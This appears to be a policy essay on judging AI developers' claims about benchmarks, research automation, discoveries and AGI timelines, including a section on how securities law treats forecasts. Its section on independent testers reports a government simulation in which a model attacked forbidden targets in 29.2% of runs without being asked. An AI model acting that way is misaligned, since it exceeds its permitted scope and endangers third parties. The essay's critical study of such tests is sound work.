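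| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The higher-scoring setup also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

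OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. Many news outlets compared this with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own reporters did the same. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison still shows an eightfold improvement.

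Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI reasonably complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official set-up, the Standard harness, understated what Sol could do. But tripling Sol's 7.8% gives only about 23%, so if that gain also holds on the games used for the official scores, Astra is far better than Sol under either set-up.

The Standard harness tests every company's model the same way, so 62.7% is the better score for comparing developers. The 99.9% score is more useful to a regulator who wants to know the most a system can do, because customers and criminals can use helpful software too. Neither score proves that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize explicitly says it isn't claiming this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

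The harness may matter even more for some other models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The result is unverified, and Strands Agents was testing its own software. If the result is right, anyone relying on the official score would have badly underestimated what Opus 5 could do with suitable tools.

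Companies can also choose favourable conditions for comparisons with people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude analysed a laboratory's measurements of a chemical sample and wrote a report within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. That makes Claude look about 230 times faster. But a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to do the analysis by hand, so Claude was at most about 2.4 times faster at the actual work.

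### Grading one's own work

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic acknowledged that these figures were based on its own models' ratings of Claude's contribution. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it said that month that it had built an "automated research intern".

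Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. That is probably true, so Anthropic has some justification for using internal evidence. But it also means that nobody outside Anthropic can check the index without seeing the work that the models rated.

The low figure for February is some evidence that the ratings aren't simply inflated in Claude's favor. If the raters often credited Claude with work that people had led, they would presumably have done so in February too, and the index would have started well above 1%. This assumes that the raters and their instructions stayed the same. The raters could also have made more mistakes in August, when Claude was doing more and it was harder to tell helping from leading.

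What the 26% means for the speed of research is another matter. Anthropic's system card reports no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that Claude's 26% of the work became instantaneous and that the other 74% took as long as before. Research would then go faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Even this overstates the effect, since Claude's work takes time and its experiments need chips. To double the pace, Claude would also have to make the remaining work about 1.5 times faster. The system card therefore suggests that the total effect is less than a doubling.

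Anthropic also assessed the pace of its own progress, and it had an interest in that result too, since a sustained doubling would have alarmed regulators. But readers who hear only the 26% figure will probably imagine much faster progress than Anthropic has measured.

### Who deserves the credit

The molecular machine that Amodei described is a group of genes found mainly in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One gene makes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A long series of DNA repeats next to that gene resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude discovered the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

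Anthropic asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions. The agents scored 3,564 candidates and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Laboratory tests confirmed that the cell produces separate short RNAs from the repeats. The scientists haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active.

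Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, sets out his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application that includes them. His group had noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. It hadn't published any of this, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that he told Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, that Claude also had access to parts of his research environment, including Google Drive and Slack messages.

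Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. There is no evidence that Mestre's work reached the model, and he told CNN he couldn't show it had. He thinks it more likely that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

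The evidence supports him on that point. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes, supplied the database and gave the agents five starting examples. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior specialists. The lead author once worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company claims novelty for the repeats and the neighbouring gene.

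Claude still seems to have done something difficult. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session records show Claude finding the pattern by looking directly at the DNA. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that giving an AI system a broad direction and letting it judge what was interesting was "a real shift" from asking it to analyse a dataset. Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing the exact prompts and full records, which would show how much guidance the agents had, though they couldn't prove what was in Claude's training data.

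The finding was new to the published literature, though not to some specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. A fair but less exciting description would be that Claude noticed a pattern that specialists had seen but not published.

A second result raised the same question in November. Anthropic used Claude to find genes that might let bacteria and viruses make vaults, hollow particles whose purpose in animal cells is unknown. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that the scientists tested 44 of the genes. Fifteen produced protein that they could purify, and electron microscopy showed that seven of those formed vault-like particles. The experiment makes the result hard to dismiss as hype. But Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the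 project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Mestre again saw a suspicious overlap with his own work, and Anthropic again denied any influence.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved 10 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website tracking the problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. He had marked the problems "open" because he didn't know of any solution, and GPT-5 had found old papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

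Finding the papers was useful, but it wasn't what Weil had claimed. Within three months, though, AI systems did solve such a problem. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument that settled problem 728 on Bloom's list, and another AI system turned that argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line.

A larger trial that winter showed how unusual such successes still were. A Google DeepMind team ran its AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of its answers and found fundamental errors in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 problems had already been solved in the literature. Someone who saw only the five answers that seemed new would have had a much better impression of the system than the mathematicians who graded all 200.

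In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Leading mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the argument and wrote their own account of it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that several Erdős problems are now being solved each month. That is a company's summary, but mathematicians can check each proof without trusting the company or having access to its model.

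### What independent testers found

Research is harder to check than mathematics because it involves deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't copy the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the work and rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

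Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. Agents that satisfied the judges half the time would still fail both cases a quarter of the time. The judges had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have been hard to please. Still, the result is a useful check on Anthropic's 26%, because an agent can run a project from start to finish without producing research an expert would accept.

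In June 2026, METR produced three incompatible estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model can finish in half of its attempts, and didn't consider them robust. METR measures each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, fits a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, that point is beyond the data, so METR has to extrapolate.

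Small differences then matter a lot. Suppose a model's odds of success fall by 45% each time a task doubles in length, and the longest tasks in the test are 20 that take eight hours each.

| Eight-hour tasks completed | Success rate | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 13 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 21 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 40 hours |

Four tasks are enough to triple the estimate, so the result could depend on how a few doubtful runs are scored. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A developer that quotes a longer time horizon may be right, but METR's tests can't confirm it.

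The UK's AI Security Institute has found clearer evidence about hacking. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics suspected that its warnings were a sales pitch. In the institute's tests, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that might take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

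Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so a real attack would be harder. But a single success was enough to show that the model could complete the simulated attack. In May the institute reported that the newest models were ahead of the trend it had measured earlier on its hacking tasks, so its testers had been expecting slower progress.

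The institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra confirmed another large gain and raised doubts about one of OpenAI's safety claims. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on forbidden targets through software those targets relied on, without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

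The two tests measure different things, though they seem to rank the models in opposite orders. The institute counted only completed attacks, so Sol may have tried as often as Astra and failed more. In that case, the institute's result would partly reflect Astra's greater skill. Even so, the 29.2% figure is hard to reconcile with any general claim that Astra stays within its limits. OpenAI's 0% may be accurate for the test it designed, but a customer or regulator would be wrong to rely on it elsewhere.

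### Which claims held up

Developers' claims have held up best when outsiders could examine what a model did or produced. Mathematicians could read the proofs, and the institute could watch Mythos Preview take over a network. Two outside laboratories tested the protein designs in Anthropic's post and found that Claude had produced working binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) for 14 of 15 targets, although most of its individual designs failed. The company had an interest in the result each time, but its claim was still broadly right.

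The inflated claims were mostly about what a result meant. GPT-5 did find solutions to Erdős problems, but it hadn't come up with them itself. Claude did spot the repeats, but it wasn't the first to notice them and didn't work wholly independently. Claims about how much research a model leads may be true, but they remain unproven because outsiders haven't seen the underlying work. An official who hears such a claim could reasonably accept that the model did roughly what the company describes, but be much more doubtful about words like "autonomous", "novel" and "human-level".

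Sceptics also made mistakes. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even an AI system that could solve the games would need many more moves than a person. It set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It would have been a more serious mistake for a government to dismiss the companies' claims about hacking as marketing, because its own testers could have shown it that the danger was real.

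## How past predictions by AI companies turned out

Many of the dates AI executives gave in their forecasts of 2024 and 2025 have now passed. A few predictions came true on time, several ran late, and others were too vague to judge. Outside experts made large mistakes too, often by expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### How to score a timeline claim

To score a timeline claim, a reader needs the speaker's exact words, the date, a definition of the predicted result, and some idea of how likely the speaker thought it was. Someone also has to judge the outcome, ideally not an employee of the speaker.

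The exact words matter because news reports often make predictions sound more certain than they were. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in 12 months, according to the transcript (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported in a photo caption that he said it would.

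A prediction's delay ratio is the time the result actually took divided by the time predicted. A ratio of 1 means the result came on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as predicted. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so Simon's delay ratio was about 4. If a result still hasn't arrived, dividing the time elapsed so far by the time predicted gives a minimum for the ratio.

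The delay ratio leaves out how confident the speaker was. The Brier score includes it by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. At the same event, Amodei said he was 70 to 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. Using the midpoint of 75%, he will score 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

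A prediction that something "may" happen can't be scored. If it doesn't happen, a speaker who meant 20% should score 0.04 and one who meant 80% should score 0.64, but the audience can't tell which probability the speaker meant. Either speaker can also claim to have been right whatever happens.

Vague definitions cause as much trouble, because people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is AGI. In October 2025 Altman said he would rather aim for an automated AI researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. That is a sensible choice, as long as the company defines what counts as an automated AI researcher before the deadline.

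### What five executives predicted

The table below covers statements by Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They made these statements between April 2024 and January 2026. Each statement gives a date or period and concerns what AI will do, not what a company will earn. For each man, the table lists one claim that had come due by early December 2026, whether or not it proved correct, and one that hadn't. It includes a third claim from Altman, about OpenAI's AI research intern, because this section examines that case below.

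| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can find "novel insights" will likely arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met in May 2026 |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Altman, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
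| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70 to 80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Missed, on most readings |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined (about 100% likely) | 2030 | Not yet due |
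| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials, he hoped, by the end of the year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, July 2025 | AGI (50% likely) | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that can do the work of a mid-level software engineer, probably in 2025 | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Zuckerberg, January 2026 | AI starting to change dramatically how people work | End of 2026 | Not yet due, and too vague to score |

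The clearest success is Altman's forecast, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, that AI would produce novel insights. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, which outside mathematicians checked, came within the year he named. Altman deserves credit for a real forecast because he said this was "likely".

Musk made his 2024 prediction in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. Both times, almost two years apart, he predicted that this was at most two years away. Hassabis also moved his date for the drug trials, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. He was talking about his own company's plans, and drug trials can be delayed for reasons that have little to do with AI.

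Zuckerberg's claim about engineers is hard to settle because companies don't agree on what a mid-level engineer does. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But Anthropic's engineers are presumably better than average, so Claude may have matched engineers at an ordinary company sooner.

The table isn't a random sample of these men's predictions, so it can't show how often they are wrong. But every clear miss in it came from expecting something too soon.

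### Whose code did AI write?

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, but he didn't say whose. Fortune took him to mean everyone's code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, read him more charitably as meaning code at Anthropic.

Even within Anthropic, the answer depends on what counts as code. Engineers merge some of their code into the company's shared codebase, but they run a lot of it once and throw it away. About seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research estimated that AI was writing roughly half of Anthropic's merged code, and probably closer to 90% of all code if every useful script counted. It based these estimates on public statements and conversations with staff, because Anthropic hadn't published a precise figure.

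In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the higher figure its leaders had been quoting, 90% or more, includes scripts and experimental code. It considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and people didn't type all of the remaining lines by hand.

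The figures are much lower for the rest of the software industry. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, used a classifier to detect AI-written code in over 30 million GitHub contributions and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* dates that figure to around the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites a later analysis of 4.2 million developers, which found that AI wrote 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026. The two studies counted different kinds of code, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI's share fell.

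| Whose code | Evidence | Delay ratio, against six months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, including throwaway scripts | Probably near 90% by October 2025 | 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.2 |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | 14 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3 or more |
| Everybody's production code | About 27% in early 2026 | 21 ÷ 6 = 3.5 or more |

The middle row assumes that the share of merged code didn't pass 90% before May 2026. The last row assumes that the whole industry didn't rise from 27% to 90% between February and December. All these ratios double if they are measured against three months, the early end of Amodei's range.

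So the same prediction could be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on how it was read. It would have given useful warning to a regulator who wanted to know how AI companies would soon be working, but it would have misled an official planning for unemployed programmers across the country.

Amodei's assessment of his own prediction is a bigger problem than the delay. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI now wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research concludes that his offhand statements deserve little trust, particularly where he gains from making AI progress look fast. It has more trust in specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, because the company has more ways of catching errors in them.

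Redwood Research also estimated the size of the error. It reads Amodei's forecast as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months, and its writer thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit", which means giving slightly more than twice the probability to what actually happened. Amodei's implied chance of failure was 35%, so the writer's must have been a little above 70%. That is a modest advantage, and the writer expected the real figure to reach 90% within 9 to 15 months of the prediction.

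Having AI write 90% of the code wouldn't mean that engineers got ten times as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood Research guessed that their productivity would less than double.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. Altman added the next day that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips and that "we may totally fail at this goal" (timkellogg.me, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). The Information still called the goal a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

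A goal differs from a forecast because the company can work towards it and choose what counts as success. Altman's post didn't define "intern". OpenAI defined the term in *Research acceleration* (2026), the 6 September announcement in which it declared the goal met. An intern meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that standard OpenAI was slightly early, with a delay ratio of about 0.9.

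Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI did at least publish some unfavorable evidence, reporting that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

That doesn't contradict the definition, which allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But the definition also covers tasks of a few days, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks get harder. Suppose an agent has an even chance of getting through each six-hour stretch without help. A three-day task has four such stretches, at eight working hours a day, so the chance of finishing it unaided is:

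0.5^4 ≈ 6%

OpenAI's figures don't show whether this is about right, because the company didn't publish a separate success rate for tasks lasting several days. It also didn't compare the agents with human interns given the same work, which would have been the most natural test. The announcement doesn't return to the hundreds of thousands of chips.

The goal seems to have been partly met. OpenAI's researchers use agents for a great deal of work, and by mid-August the agents logged about three working days for every one a person worked. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work. Whether this amounts to an intern depends on how the term is defined, and nobody outside the company had a chance to agree to the definition.

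The same problem will be more serious for OpenAI's next goal, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. An intern can need help, but a system that needs someone else to choose the questions and judge the answers might not count as a researcher. OpenAI still has over a year to publish a test for whether it has met this goal.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's best-known forecast is close to its deadline. In March 2025, the company told the White House in a formal submission on AI policy that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). On the web page announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027. The company attributed this forecast to an October 2024 essay, in which Amodei had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

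The prediction had changed from a possibility to an expectation in five months, with no explanation. In the same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he estimated two to four years, a range that ends in March 2029. Anyone judging Anthropic's accuracy has to decide which of these statements to treat as its forecast.

The definition of powerful AI is better than most. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface available to a person doing digital work, work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment through digital connections.

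By early December 2026 the evidence was mixed. AI had produced new mathematics that experts accepted, but its best-known discovery in biology was in dispute, and most disciplines had nothing comparable. In a June report, Anthropic expected that, if the trend held, AI would in 2026 manage work that takes a person days, and in 2027 work that takes weeks. By the company's own figures, then, at least one part of the definition was unlikely to be met by the end of 2026.

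By then, Amodei had already moved his latest date for powerful AI from early 2027 to January 2028. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, and Dagens' *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* reports that he now put powerful AI one to two years away. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* also mentions two years. If powerful AI arrives in January 2028, the delay ratio for the March 2025 forecast will be about 1.4, a respectable result for such an ambitious claim.

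In 2025, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would admit an error about powerful AI late or not at all. The January essay partly eases this concern, since it gave a later date well before the old one had passed. But Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is small for the trend he was describing, which covered many years, but a two-year error would be as long as the whole period of a forecast made two years ahead.

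A deliberate slowdown would make scoring harder still. In September 2026 Amodei argued for gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He evidently thought they hadn't reached those levels yet. If developers do slow down, powerful AI may arrive late because they chose to delay it, and anyone using the delay ratio will count that delay as a forecasting error.

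### Where experts were too slow

Poor forecasts of human-level AI are much older than today's companies. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive, the earliest from about 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the year. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts. Today's executives tend to give dates one to five years away, so their mistakes are much easier to detect.

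Surveys of experts have a different weakness, because small changes in wording produce very different dates. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. When the group asked the same question about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job.

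The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Combining the two gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events in many fields, gave 2047 rather than 2050.

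In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI much sooner, with "weakly general" AI arriving in August 2028 and a more demanding version in October 2032. Metaculus defines both by lists of tests, which makes its questions easier to settle, but a system can get credit for passing tests that no longer seem important.

None of these AGI forecasts can be checked yet, but some narrower ones by similar groups can. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students, and the typical answer was in about 34 years. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90. The score is self-reported and the problems were already public, but other developers had similar results by then.

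In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster answered 2035 and the median AI expert 2030. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and the contest's own graders confirmed the result. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance of this happening by then, and the experts about 9%.

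| Forecast | Time predicted | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2016, on the Putnam | 34 years | 9 years | 0.3 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, on the Olympiad | 13 years | Under 3 years | 0.2 |
| AI experts in 2022, on the Olympiad | 8 years | Under 3 years | 0.3 |
| *AI 2027* in 2025, on progress that year | Various | Various | 1.3 to 1.5 |

The last row refers to a scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. They later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that AI had advanced at 65 to 75% of the pace they had expected. The delay ratios are 1 divided by those figures. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, this would take 31 to 35 months and happen between late 2027 and early 2028.

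*AI 2027* is evidence against the idea that only fundraising makes people predict AI progress too early. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and had no model to sell, but his predictions were also too early. People who work closely with AI may expect faster progress because they see more of it, or because people who expect the most from AI are most likely to choose such work. The AI Futures Project also graded its own predictions, as OpenAI did, but its result was less flattering.

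The available cases may overstate how often executives' forecasts are too fast and experts' forecasts too slow. A 34-year forecast made in 2016 can be scored by 2026 only if it was far too slow, because otherwise the event hasn't happened yet. A six-month forecast can be proved too fast within a year. The experts' errors on mathematics are still too large to dismiss, and the institute itself thinks recent test results show its median expert substantially underestimating progress.

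A government would have planned badly if it had relied only on AI companies or only on superforecasters. It would have prepared for superhuman AI in 2025 if it had accepted Musk's dates, and a mathematics result would have surprised it by coming ten years before the superforecasters expected. The companies' optimistic forecasts have recently been more accurate for narrow skills that a test can measure, but outsiders have had good reason to expect AGI or the replacement of whole professions to take longer than the companies claim.

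### How the law treats a forecast

American securities law treats forecasts more leniently than statements of fact, except when a company is going public. Under the main anti-fraud rule, investors who sue over a misleading statement have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Congress worried that fear of such lawsuits was stopping companies from publishing forecasts, so in 1995 it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act's safe harbour protects a company that identifies a statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

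The Act expressly excludes initial public offerings from the safe harbour. The safe harbour also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so a private developer isn't protected even when raising money from a few large investors. It also doesn't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

The exclusion matters because the law on share offerings is stricter. Buyers can sue over an important false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A forecast isn't false just because it turns out wrong, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in a case about the company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If a prospectus predicted an automated researcher by 2028 but omitted tests in which agents needed help with most day-long tasks,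 investors might have a case even if the executives believed the date. Courts can still protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings, under an older doctrine that does apply to public offerings.

Companies preparing to list also have to be careful about what they say outside the prospectus, because the SEC restricts early promotion of shares. When Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, it gave neither a price nor a number of shares. SEC rules let a private company keep publishing ordinary factual information about its business then, but that protection doesn't cover forecasts.

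Three days later, however, Anthropic published its report on AI building AI, which included the prediction about tasks that take weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that the report appeared just as the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic made the prediction conditional on a trend and described how the trend might stall. The report was about AI in general and also discussed a pause in development, so it is hard to call it an advertisement for shares, though it may have increased demand for them.

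Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), became public on 26 October. It warns investors not to expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk. Such warnings inform investors, but they also help protect the company in court, so their length doesn't show how candid the company is.

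Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing is. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes its warning that self-improving AI could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger considerably. He also finds that Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI that can improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors in Anthropic are betting on a claim about when such AI will arrive, whether or not the filing gives a date.

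Once a company has listed, the safe harbour covers its later forecasts, as long as they aren't part of the offering. Anthropic has had that protection since November. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, also has it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Amodei and Musk can therefore predict AGI on an earnings call, with suitable warnings, at less legal risk than in a prospectus.

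Investors and officials can use this difference. If a chief executive gives a date for AGI in interviews but the prospectus leaves it out, the company's lawyers may have doubted that it could support the date, or they may just have been as cautious as lawyers usually are. A dated forecast in a prospectus would deserve more weight than the same forecast on a podcast, because the company would take a greater risk by printing it.

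## Ways to make disclosure credible

Investors can sue over a false prospectus, so companies have a reason to write one carefully. Officials have few comparable ways to make developers careful about what they tell a government, or to make them disclose anything. Most proposed remedies try to make true claims easier to prove, make silence look more suspicious, catch more lies, or reduce what a developer loses by telling the truth.

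### Reports on internal models

In October 2026 the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the group's August 2026 blueprint, explains how such disclosure reports could work.

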